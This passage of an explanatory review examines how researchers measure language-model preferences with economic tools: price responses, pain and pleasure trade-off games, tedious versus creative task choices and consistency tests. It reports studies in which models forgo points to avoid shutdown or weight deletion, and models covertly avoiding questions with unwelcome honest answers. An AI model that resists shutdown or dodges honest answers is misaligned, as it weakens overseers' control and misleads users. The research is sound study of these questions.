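Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether it would buy each product, and asked about 1,000 people a similar question. People bought less as the price rose. GPT-4o mini's demand first rose with price and then fell, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero. The model may have treated very low prices as suspect, but it may also have learned that people usually buy groceries at around the normal price.

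They trace the problem to an ambiguity in the question. "The coffee costs £5" can mean that someone has set the price at £5 while everything else stays the same, or that Ana has come across a café where coffee happens to cost £5. In the second case, she can reasonably guess that the café is upmarket and that its neighbours are expensive. Most of the text that models learn from describes prices people came across, so a model may assume the second meaning when the researcher intended the first.

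Buecheler and colleagues reduced this problem by showing both products and their prices in the same prompt, so the model didn't have to guess the other product's price. They acknowledge that a model could still treat the higher price as a sign of quality.

### A doll whose price and popularity rose together

A positive relationship between price and demand doesn't show that high prices attract buyers. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market with 50 buyers, all run by Google's Gemma 3 27B. The buyers bid for food, gadgets, clothes and accessories over five days. In the main version, they also went on first dates, where each learned about one item the other was wearing and then talked at length.

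Most goods had negative price elasticities, such as −3.08 for food. A collectible doll called a Labubu had an elasticity of +1.45, so purchases tended to rise with its price. The doll looks like a Veblen good, which becomes more attractive as its price rises, but the dates could also have made it popular, and that popularity could have raised the price.

To find out, the researchers repeated the simulation with every price fixed at its starting level.

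| Version | Status goods as a share of bids | Status goods as a share of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| No dates, prices can change | 12% | 21% |
| Dates, prices can change | 31% | 35% |
| Dates, prices fixed | 45% | 48% |

Demand for status goods was highest when their prices could not rise, so rising prices had been reducing demand and can't explain its growth. Cross and colleagues conclude that the demand came from social contact.

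The experiment supports that conclusion for price increases, but it provides less evidence about price levels. Luxury goods started out far more expensive than ordinary ones, and buyers could have inferred from this which goods carried status. The researchers found a similar effect of dates with invented brands, which the model could not have known from its training, but those brands also had luxury prices and descriptions. Giving half of the invented luxury brands ordinary prices would show whether the price level mattered.

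### Fees and rewards as hints

A model can also treat a price as a hint from whoever wrote the prompt. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), models chose products from pictures of shop shelves, and the instructions largely determined whether prices affected their choices. When the instructions did not mention price, the larger hosted models could read the prices on at least 99 per cent of shelves but chose by product rather than price. When the instructions described a shopper on a budget, all three models chose a product less often each time its price rose.

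The instructions in the room experiment gave no such guidance. Tagliabue and Dung concede that a model might have interpreted a cost as positive. A fee of 20 coins for the letters on a model's favourite subjects could suggest that those letters were the most valuable. The models had seen the opening words of every letter, so they did not need the fee to judge the contents, but they could still have used it to guess what the designers considered important.

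Some of the models' comments suggest that they looked for meaning in the prices. Opus 4 called it "a cruel irony" that hostile letters paid the most while the conversations it valued earned "merely 2 coins". Sonnet 3.7 seems to have treated the rewards as the aim of a game. After collecting coins for most of a session, it said it had shown it could "effectively optimize for specific goals", although nobody had given it that goal.

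Such hints could help explain why rewards changed the models' choices more than charges did. Suppose a model takes any large number beside a room as a sign that the room matters. When rooms charge for entry, the hint draws the model towards A while the fee pushes it away, so the combined effect per coin is λ − σ. When rooms pay, the hint and the payment both draw it towards D, so the combined effect is λ + σ.

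For Sonnet 4, the log ratio of A letters to D letters fell by 1.4 under charges and 2.1 under rewards. Dividing both by the 18-coin difference and solving for λ and σ gives about 0.10 and 0.02 respectively. For Sonnet 3.7, which hardly responded to charges, λ and σ would be almost equal. On this account, the model processed the fees, but their effects as a cost and as a hint nearly cancelled out.

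This is only one possible explanation. The models could collect rewards repeatedly, which might account for the whole difference. A high payment can also signal a bad option, since employers often pay extra for unpleasant work. If the models had interpreted the rewards that way, the hint would have pushed them away from D.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

Researchers can separate liking, price-quality inference and the dislike of paying by removing one at a time. The table gives the predicted percentage of choices that go to A for three imaginary agents, all of which choose A 71 per cent of the time when it costs 20 coins and D costs 2. One is the agent from the earlier example. Another infers less from price but doesn't care about coins. The last infers nothing from price and likes A's letters 2.7 units more than D's.

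| Imaginary agent | Original fees | Fees swapped | Fees revealed after the choice | Fees announced as random | Same letters in both rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers quality from price, dislikes paying | 71 | 29 | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| Infers quality from price, ignores coins | 71 | 29 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Likes A, dislikes paying | 71 | 99 | 94 | 71 | 14 |

If the experimenter reveals the fees only after the choice, price can't affect the choice either as a cost or as a sign of quality, so the choice shows how much the agent likes A. This method can't distinguish the first two agents. To do that, the experimenter has to keep the cost but stop the agent from inferring quality from price, either by announcing that the fees are random or by making the quality of both options clear.

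An announcement might say that a random number generator set the fees and that they are unrelated to the letters. Gui and Toubia tried something similar with groceries. Telling models that the price was random reduced the error in their predictions of people's choices for every model tested, by amounts ranging from 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from a change of role, because the new prompt also asked the model to predict a customer's answer as an expert, while the old one asked it to be the customer. A cleaner test would change only the sentence about how the prices were set.

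Offering two copies of the same product is the simplest way to disclose quality fully. *Seeing Like a Shopper* describes shelves that held two copies of a product, one at 0.8 times the list price and the other at 1.25 times. One model chose the cheaper copy 59 per cent of the time, so it responded only weakly to price. Buecheler and colleagues found larger differences between models when the choice was between closely matched headphones. When one pair cost 10 per cent more, Llama 3.3 70B never chose it and Claude Haiku chose it 18 per cent of the time. No model in their main comparison chose the more expensive pair more than half the time, so any quality the models inferred from the price did not outweigh the extra cost.

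Disclosing more information can lead a model to give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When Gui and Toubia added the price of a competing product to a question about Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers are less strict, partly because many never check the other price.

In the room experiment, a researcher could let the model read several complete letters from each room before mentioning fees, then ask it to choose a room for the rest of the session. The program would then reveal the fees and let the model switch. In some sessions it would tell the model that the fees were random, and in others that someone who had read all the letters had set them. If the model stayed in A more often when an informed reader had set the fees, it would be using the price as evidence about the letters,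 even after reading some of them.

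## Costs stated in a prompt and costs the model bears

Suppose a friend asks Ana whether she would walk two miles in the rain for a good cup of coffee. She says yes, which takes no effort. If the friend then names a café two miles away and Ana sets off, she has to walk there in the rain.

Costs in experiments on language models can be stipulated or borne. A stipulated cost exists only in the prompt, like the coins in the four-room experiment. A borne cost is one the agent actually incurs by choosing, such as having to do the longer of two tasks. The benefit can also be real or stipulated. A model that pays to read a letter does get to read it, but a model that chooses a promised moment of pleasure may not receive any pleasure.

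### What a model could run short of

Ana can run short of money, time and energy. It isn't obvious what a language model could run short of.

The prompt usually tells the model to collect as many points as it can, which gives points a stated purpose that the coins in the four-room experiment lacked. A model trained to follow instructions therefore has some reason to collect them, but giving them up shows only how it ranks that instruction against something else.

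An agent can run out of turns. Wang and colleagues gave 20 models some "free time" with a terminal and web access, and their program ended each session after ten turns. GPT-5.4 tended to read astronomy news, and it couldn't use those turns for something else, such as drawing fractals. But the prompt didn't mention the limit, so the models couldn't have known to ration their turns.

Tokens look like a better candidate for a cost the model bears, because a model has to produce every token of its answer. But the user pays for them, and models don't seem to use them sparingly. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines the effort setting that many models now have, which controls how much a model reasons and checks its work. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting still cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one set of programming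 tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The researchers conclude that effort works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that the model adjusts to the task.

When models chose their own setting from a description of the task, their choices balanced cost and success no more reliably than random choices did.

These results don't prove that using tokens has no cost for a model. An employee told to check everything three times will also take longer over easy jobs, even though the checking takes effort. Training can also penalise token use. Sun, Kwon and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K3 penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget, and that the developers of another model, Inkling, applied a penalty for each token during part of its training. A model trained this way may tend to be brief even when longer answers carry no penalty.

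Work is the remaining candidate for a cost the model bears. A model that chooses the longer task has to do it, but the extra work is a cost only if the model would rather avoid it. Models don't avoid activity in general. In Wang and colleagues' free sessions, the more capable models used more tools and more turns, although they could stop at any time.

### Giving up a point to avoid stated pain

The best-known early test used costs that were stated only in the prompt. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) instructed nine models to maximise their points in a game where picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In one version, picking 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain". In another, picking 2 brought a feeling of pleasure. They varied the intensity, with numbers from 1 to 10 or words from "extremely mild"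 to "excruciating" (or "exhilarating" for pleasure), and collected 50 answers at each level. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models picked 3 every time.

Keeling and colleagues counted a trade-off when most of a model's answers switched away from 3 once the intensity passed a threshold. Four models made at least one trade-off.

| Model | Pain in numbers | Pain in words | Pleasure in numbers | Pleasure in words |
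|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o mini | No | No | No | Yes |

That makes ten trade-offs out of a possible 36. Some of the other models followed fixed rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain, but almost always chose points over pleasure of any intensity. The researchers suggest that training for harmlessness may explain why some models avoided all pain, and training for helpfulness may explain why some kept maximising points.

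On the verbal scale, Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three-quarters of runs when the pain was described as "extremely intense", but in fewer than one in ten when it was "excruciating". Command R+ also went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating". Both models may have misjudged which words meant worse pain.

A model in this game never has to give up more than one point, because picking 2 avoids the pain. The experimenters made the pain worse but didn't change how many points a model loses by avoiding it. To find out how many points a model would give up, they would also have to increase that loss, just as Mason and colleagues added weight to the mink's doors.

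The more basic difficulty is that the model loses nothing outside the text, and nothing in the experiment was designed to cause it pain. Keeling and colleagues accept that a model might produce a human-like answer by using a representation of how strongly pain motivates people, without being motivated by pain itself. They suggest their results could help in developing tests of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

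### Shutdown, deletion and free time

Pain may have been the wrong threat for a language model, which has no body. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced pain with outcomes that might matter more to an AI system. Depending on the version, picking 3 now led to reduced computing power, a loss of recent capabilities, a period of shutdown, a period of human oversight, or a chance that someone would delete the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. They tested eight models at 11 levels of intensity, including zero, with 50 answers at each level.

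Of the 48 combinations of model and outcome, 23 showed a statistically significant effect of intensity, but only five (10.4 per cent) met the researchers' standard for a coherent trade-off. Four of the five had a sharp threshold, and three of those four concerned deletion. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro under threat of losing capabilities, responded gradually. The paper's introduction gives 8.3 per cent, which matches the four sharp thresholds alone.

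The standard excludes some large responses. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 90 percentage points as the loss of capabilities grew longer, but this counts as a weak trade-off because the change from one level to the next was too uneven. With 50 answers per level, chance can make a smooth curve look uneven. The low total therefore partly reflects how much regularity the researchers required.

Some responses that meet the standard may also involve no weighing. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points only when the chance of deletion was zero. A simple rule against risking deletion would produce the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points until the chance of deletion reached 50 per cent, so it accepted a 40 per cent chance for one extra point. If it believed the prompt, it apparently placed very little value on its own weights. It may instead have treated the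 threat as part of a game.

Another possibility is that the models avoided shutdown only to keep earning points. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which counts against that explanation. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers read as partial support for the explanation. But the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, and the new version had a fifth as many answers, so the loss of significance could easily come from the smaller sample.

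Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not carry out these scenarios. An outside researcher can't delete Claude's weights or give it an afternoon off, but she can let a model choose its work and then hold it to that choice.

### Choosing a list and then completing it

In each trial of Wang and colleagues' experiment on tedious and creative tasks, a model saw two lists of the same kind of task, one twice as long as the other. It named its choice on the first line of its answer and then had to complete that list. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. For most tasks, the pairs ranged from 5 and 10 items to 80 and 160. Each model completed 900 trials.

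The researchers estimated how often a model would choose the shorter list at each output length, averaged these estimates over the lengths the model typically produced, and compared the results for tedious and creative tasks. A model that chose the shorter list 70 per cent of the time for tedious tasks and 45 per cent for creative ones would have a tedium gap of 25 percentage points.

The gap was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a public index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do. The weaker correlation could be due to chance in such a small group. The more capable reasoning models chose shorter tedious lists and longer creative ones.

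Part of the trend could come from position bias. A model that always takes the first option will have a gap of about zero, even if it has a strong dislike of sorting. In the paper's other experiments, models that never reason before answering had much larger position biases on average, and the researchers corrected for this, but the tedium gap formula has no such correction. The problem is less serious for the reasoning models, which generally had smaller position biases and also show the clearest trend.

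### Why doing the task matters

Economists call an experiment incentive-compatible when participants do best by choosing what they really prefer. If Ana has to walk whichever route she picks, she has a reason not to pretend that she loves long walks. Wang and colleagues apply this reasoning to models, which have to do the work that comes with their choice. They add that this is true even if a model suspects a test, and that it is hard to guess which list an experimenter would want it to choose.

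This reasoning is partly circular, because having to do the task gives a model a reason to choose honestly only if it cares which task it does, and the experiment is meant to test whether it cares. Still, a model that didn't care would have no obvious reason to treat sorting differently from writing metaphors, so the difference needs an explanation.

The model's choices could reflect a dislike of tedium or the size of the numbers in the prompt. The prompt gives the number of items in each list, not the number of tokens they will take. A metaphor takes many more tokens than a Roman numeral, so when two lists take the same number of tokens, the tedious one will often have far more items. A model that only avoided high numbers would then seem to dislike tedium. Five of the six tasks used the same list lengths, so the researchers could check this by comparing choices where the number of items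 was equal.

Fear of mistakes, or at least training against them, could also lead a model to choose fewer conversions. If a model converts each temperature correctly 99 per cent of the time, it has about a 45 per cent chance of getting a list of 80 entirely right, but only a 20 per cent chance with a list of 160. Metaphors have no single right answer, so concern for accuracy alone would give a model less reason to choose fewer of them. Replacing the conversions with equally dull work that the model never gets wrong would help to separate the effect of accuracy from that of tedium.

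### Tokens as a measure of effort

Wang and colleagues measured effort by the number of output tokens, including any reasoning. They call this the best proxy available but concede that exertion in a model, if it exists, may be more complex.

Token counts roughly measure how much computation a model performs. But how hard a task feels to a person often doesn't match how much they produce. Ana may find ten minutes of tax forms harder than an hour of writing to a friend, because the forms bore her and she would rather be doing something else. Nobody has established that a model has anything comparable to boredom or fatigue.

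A model that produces little output can still use a lot of computation. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved both with reasoning switched off and at low effort, it took about four times as many steps with reasoning off and cost 4.6 times as much, according to Sun, Kwon and colleagues. Most of the extra cost came from the model rereading the growing record of its work.

The tedium experiment gives a reason to doubt that models are avoiding tokens themselves. If every token deterred the model equally and the results were worth nothing to it, it should avoid tedious and creative lists of the same length equally. Either some tokens deter it more than others, or it gets something from creative work that makes up for the extra tokens. The choices don't show which. The reasoning models that chose longer creative lists may have been attracted partly by the extra work, as a parrot may be when it works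 for food it could have free.

### Preferences between kinds of work

When Wang and colleagues had models choose which of two questions to answer, all 20 tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one with a comfortable answer about 14 per cent of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user. They found an even stronger aversion to obscene questions.

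In another experiment, models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. They favoured scientific and technical work and tended to avoid real estate. To save money, the program cut off each answer after 300 tokens, so the models never did most of the work they had chosen. They had no warning of the cutoff, so they chose as if they would have to finish the work.

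Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic has run related tests of revealed preferences between tasks, published in the system cards (documents released with new models) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. These tests covered only Claude models and five features of a task: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent it was, and how much agency it involved.

### Working for a preferred outcome

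In demand experiments, animals work to reach things they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for similar behaviour in seven language models by testing whether they would write better to bring about outcomes they preferred.

The researchers began by giving each model hypothetical choices between outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country. They used the answers to estimate how each model ranked outcomes in four areas: animal species, countries, religions and government policies. The rankings were coherent enough to predict about 94 per cent of the choices set aside for testing.

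Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's piece won. Each pair had one piece written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking and one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the outcomes, comparing 8,400 pairs in all.

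The researchers repeated the contest with pairs of prompts that differed in other ways. The table shows the win rate, excluding ties, for the version named first.

| Difference between the prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

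The high-ranked outcomes may have improved the essays slightly, but much less than calling the model "world-class" did. The margin of error for the high-ranked outcomes is about two and a half points. A bigger gap in the ranking did not produce a bigger difference in quality, and letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

Zhou and Ackerman infer that hypothetical choices don't reveal the kind of desires that motivate animals. On this view, a disturbing ranking, such as one that values people of some nationalities above others, is not necessarily a safety problem. They also suggest that if the motivation is missing, the feelings that accompany it in people may be missing too.

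*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* gives another reason not to assume that preferences carry over from one setting to another. Models seemed to give more weight to a partner's payoff and the environment when answering questions designed to measure preferences than when playing strategic games.

But a lack of extra effort doesn't show that a ranking is meaningless. A person may sincerely think that an earthquake abroad matters more than the office party, and still put more work into the party. The experiment had no human comparison, which would have helped show how much better people write when a sponsor offers outcomes they prefer.

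### Why the incentive may have failed

The high-ranked outcomes did no better than the ordinary competition prompt, which the plea for effort easily beat. The models therefore had room to improve, so it is unlikely that the outcomes had no effect because models always write as well as they can.

Saturation could take a subtler form, however. Training may give a model a default standard of writing that only an instruction can shift. If so, a model's preferences might still affect which tasks it chooses without affecting how well it writes. The plea was an instruction, and the models responded partly by writing more, adding about 17 words to essays and about 66 to failure reports. The judges tended to prefer longer pieces.

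The models may also have doubted that a sponsor would save 1,000 people because of an essay. Zhou and Ackerman point out that harmful outcomes made the writing worse, so the models were not ignoring the sponsor. But a model trained to avoid helping with harm could react to a description of a harmful project whether or not it believed the project existed, so the result does not show that the models believed the description.

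Other experiments suggest that preferences do predict some behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and did the one they chose, and each pair came up twice. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average.

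Reported motivation also correlated modestly (0.33 to 0.41) with the quality of the work. Ability could explain part of this, since the tasks with low ratings included counting from one to a billion, which no model can finish in one answer. When Nahum and colleagues offered $1,000 for one of two tasks, the models chose that task more often. Prompts meant to motivate the models did not reliably improve their work, and telling them that the task was meaningless made the work worse. Incentives and discouragement therefore had much the same effects as in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, but preferences did predict the choice of task.

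The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) measures what the researchers call functional wellbeing, which is how far a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. The study covered 56 models, according to Gioino (2026). The measures correlated with how often models used a stop button, and the researchers conclude that models try to end bad experiences when they can. If pressing the button ends the conversation, the choice has a real effect, but it would show more about how strong the preference is if the model also had to give something up to press it.

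The scores for different activities partly match the results on tedium. Creative and intellectual work scored +1.32 and tedious tasks −0.33, although formatting data scored +0.50. Conversations with a user in crisis scored −1.34 in the Center for AI Safety's results, whereas Wang and colleagues' models preferred questions from people who sounded distressed. Both findings could be right, just as a nurse may choose to treat the worst-off patient without enjoying it. A model's choices may therefore be a poor guide to how well it fares.

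The same project shows how easily a model can accept a sacrifice that exists only in the prompt. The researchers trained models to write short texts that a model would find as appealing as possible. One described sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived comparisons, models chose such a text over saving a human life. No life was at stake, so the choice is weak evidence that a model would let a real person die for the text.

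### Borne costs and welfare

If a model's welfare depends on getting what it wants, it matters whether its preferences are really wants. Wanting something normally involves a tendency to act on it. A model can rank outcomes in a hypothetical choice without acting on the ranking, so the ranking may be only a judgement about which outcome is better. When a model picks the shorter list and then completes it, the preference has changed what the model does.

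A model can bear a cost without feeling it. A programmer could write a few lines of code that, when given a sorting task, pick the shorter of two lists and sort it. The program would bear the consequences of its choice, but we would have no reason to think it minded sorting.

Role-play also remains a possible explanation. If the Assistant is a character the model has learned to play, and that character would find sorting dull, the model may choose less sorting for that reason. Keeling and colleagues hope that evidence from inside models could help show whether representations of pleasure and pain motivate the model itself, as evidence about the nervous system does for animals. Behaviour alone is weaker evidence in a language model than in a rat, because a rat's brain has much more in common with ours.

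Zhou and Ackerman's result is evidence against a model having desires for distant outcomes that are strong enough to improve its writing. It is less informative about a model's preferences over its own activities, for which the evidence from costs the model bears is strongest.

Their experiment combined real work with a stipulated reward, while the four-room experiment offered real letters at a stipulated price. A closer equivalent of the mink's weighted door would use real work and a real reward. A model could answer an ordinary question immediately, or sort a list of words first to get a question of the kind it prefers. The researcher would lengthen the list from 10 words to 20, 40 and 80 until the model stopped choosing to sort it. As a control, the sorting would sometimes lead to another ordinary question, to check whether the model chose the longer job because it seemed more helpful.

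The program could deliver everything the prompt promised. This would avoid a problem that Mikaelson and colleagues raise about their own experiment, since some writers on AI welfare advise against offering models rewards they will never receive.

If a model sorted 80 words for the chance to write about memory or attention, two of the most common subjects in Wang and colleagues' free essays, its preference for those subjects would seem quite strong relative to its aversion to sorting. If it stopped at 10, its preference might be more like that of the capuchins, which chose one food much more often than another but would do about the same amount of work for either.

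## Whether there is a stable utility to measure

Suppose a model will sort 40 words, but not 80, to reach a question it prefers. This limit reflects something lasting about the model only if it would choose much the same way tomorrow, with the options in a different order and the request worded slightly differently. Demand curves, price coefficients and willingness to pay all depend on this stability. Without it, an experiment can still produce a precise number, but that number may apply only to the prompt tested.

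### What consistent choices look like

An economist can summarise Ana's choices between drinks by assigning each drink a utility if Ana can compare any two drinks and her choices are transitive. Transitivity means that if she chooses coffee over tea and tea over hot chocolate, she also chooses coffee over hot chocolate.

Now suppose Ana's preferences run in a circle: coffee over tea, tea over hot chocolate, and hot chocolate over coffee. She will pay 10p to swap any drink for one she prefers. A trader finds her with a coffee and sells her swaps to hot chocolate, then to tea, then back to coffee. She now has the drink she started with and is 30p poorer, and the trader can begin again. Economists call this a money pump. Ana would probably notice by the second round, but a shopping agent that starts each purchase in a new session might not.

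Some cycles arise by chance, because models choose partly at random. Tossing a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

The layout of the menu shouldn't matter either. Ana should choose the same drink whether the café lists it first or last, and whether the label is A or B.

The logit model also requires independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Sensible people break this rule. If the café adds a second brand of tea that is just as good as the first, Ana will split her tea days between them, and the odds that she picks coffee over the original tea will rise. A fairer test is to add an option plainly worse than both existing ones, which gives her no reason to change how she chooses between them.

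Choices on a budget need a different test because Ana picks a combination of drinks and prices change. In this example, she has £15 a week to spend.

| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What Ana buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's drinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £3 | £1 | 4 coffees, 3 teas | £15 | £13 |
| 2 | £1 | £3 | 3 coffees, 4 teas | £15 | £13 |

In week 1 Ana could have had the week 2 drinks and £2 change, so she seems to like the week 1 combination better. In week 2 she turned that combination down, although it would again have left her £2. If she always prefers more to less, no utility function can explain both purchases. (A buyer who judged quality by price might shop like this, since Ana buys more of whichever drink is dearer.)

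Ana has broken the generalised axiom of revealed preference. The axiom says that if a chain of purchases shows that a buyer likes combination X at least as much as combination Y, she must never buy Y when X would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases which pass a test of this kind always fit some utility function, and Hal Varian gave the axiom its modern form in 1982. Afriat also proposed measuring how serious a failure is by how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Ana's contradiction disappears at £13, or about 87 per cent of her real budget.

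Passing the test on these two budgets can mean very little, because Ana would fail only one time in 16 if she split her £15 at random each week, with every split equally likely. Researchers therefore need many budgets. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, cites an experiment in which language models divided budgets between different uses. The models' choices were highly consistent, sometimes more so than people's.

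### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a close relative of the logit model, in which each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a variance σ²:

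P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models had clearer preferences, and a utility function described their choices better. The chance of a preference cycle (choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A) fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent if choices were random. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

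Large models' choices contain few cycles, which is good evidence that the models rank the outcomes consistently but much weaker evidence that they value them. A program that always picked the alphabetically first outcome would never produce a cycle. The rankings also come mainly from stated preferences, and in Zhou and Ackerman's writing contests such rankings had little or no effect on how well the models worked.

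Wang and colleagues found a similar trend when models had to act on their choices. Across 20 models, the more capable ones had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (correlation −0.67). The models also largely agreed on which types of question they preferred, which independent noise in each model could not produce.

Part of the trend comes from position bias. A model that always picks the first option will produce many cycles when the order is random, and some of the weaker models came close to always picking it. Without the strongly biased models, the correlation was −0.60 on questions and shrank to −0.25 on professional tasks, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is right for a user who might be exploited by a money pump. But the results on professional tasks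 leave open whether more capable models have more stable preferences or only weaker position bias.

### A steady order with unsteady strength

Buchanan and Foster ran six tests on their twelve models, which chose between investments by writing a single token. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Scores across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with a label from the menu | 0.76 to 1.00 |
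| Reflexivity | Gives both labels equal probability when the investments are identical | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favours an investment with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Avoids cycles | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one investment gradually improves | 1.00 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the odds between two investments the same when a worse third one appears | 0.12 to 0.92 |

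The models ranked the investments consistently, but the strength of their preferences varied with things that should not have mattered. On the last test, a score of 0.92 for a single comparison means the third investment changed the odds between the other two by about 17 per cent, while a score of 0.12 means it changed them about fifteenfold.

However, that test penalises decisive models. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score and Gemma 4 31B the worst, but Llama's token scores responded only about a fortieth as much as Gemma's to differences in value. A model that hardly reacts to anything can score well because it also hardly reacts to a third option. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama that differed only in how strongly they were meant to respond, the version with the strongest response scored 0.50 and the one with the weakest scored 0.95.

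A fifteenfold change in the odds matters when the options are close, but it makes little practical difference when a model strongly favours one option, since odds of 10,000 to 1 become about 670 to 1. Buchanan and Foster counted how often seven open-weight models picked the same position, and therefore a different investment, after the two investments had swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one investment was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons where the models had to trade return against risk, and in 42 per cent where the two investments had about the same estimated utility.

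Position effects complicate measurements of willingness to pay because they are strongest near the point of indifference, which is where researchers have to look.

Some of the estimates of risk aversion also changed with the wording. Buchanan and Foster model the utility of an investment as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. Llama 3.1 8B's was 0.0091 when the prompt described the investments in full sentences and 0.0002 when it listed them compactly. On the first prompt Llama was one of the most cautious models in the experiment, and on the second it nearly ignored risk. Letting models reason before they answered was no cure, since position bias grew in all four models that tried it.

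### Costs inferred from medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied decisions closer to those an agent might make for a user. Models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 read a patient's details, then diagnosed an illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers separately asked each model how likely the illness was.

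They used these answers to estimate the loss each model attached to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Suppose the loss is 5 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral, and a patient has a 20 per cent chance of being ill. The expected loss is 0.8 (0.8 × 1) for diagnosing the illness and 1 (0.2 × 5) for ruling it out. Both are higher than the 0.5 for deferring, so a consistent model defers.

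The best-fitting costs correctly predicted between 61 and 82 per cent of each model's decisions, while the costs that the models reported predicted only 24 to 60 per cent. Yamin and colleagues call the consistency "substantial but imperfect", and Wang and colleagues describe it as only moderate. Even the higher figure may overstate the consistency, because in some settings the models deferred almost every case, and a deferral cost near zero correctly predicts the decisions of any model that always defers.

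When the researchers added a probability of illness to the prompt, the match rose to between 85 and 100 per cent. But the estimated costs also changed, and the models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost. This happened even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate, which gave it no new information about the patient. The models' choices were quite consistent within each prompt, but their preferences apparently differed between prompts.

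### Fair shares and selfish trades

Cook and colleagues had open-weight models divide a pot of money with another player. If the player refused the offer, the model kept the whole pot, so a selfish model would offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, although Gemma 3 offered nothing. The researchers then kept the same payoffs but described a currency trader who could offer a buyer a discount and would receive the full market value if the buyer refused. Offers moved towards zero.

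A chooser that cared only about how the money was divided would have acted the same way in both stories. But people who would share a windfall with another player might see no reason to give an institutional buyer a discount. The models' choices may likewise reflect a fairly stable standard for when fairness applies. Cook and colleagues found their new stories by trial and error, so an ordinary rewording would probably have a smaller effect.

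The model's role also affected the size of the offer. Mistral Small 3.2 advised the player dividing the pot to offer about 6 per cent of it, but offered about 51 per cent when told to act as that player. This difference could also be sensible, since an adviser has reason to put its client first.

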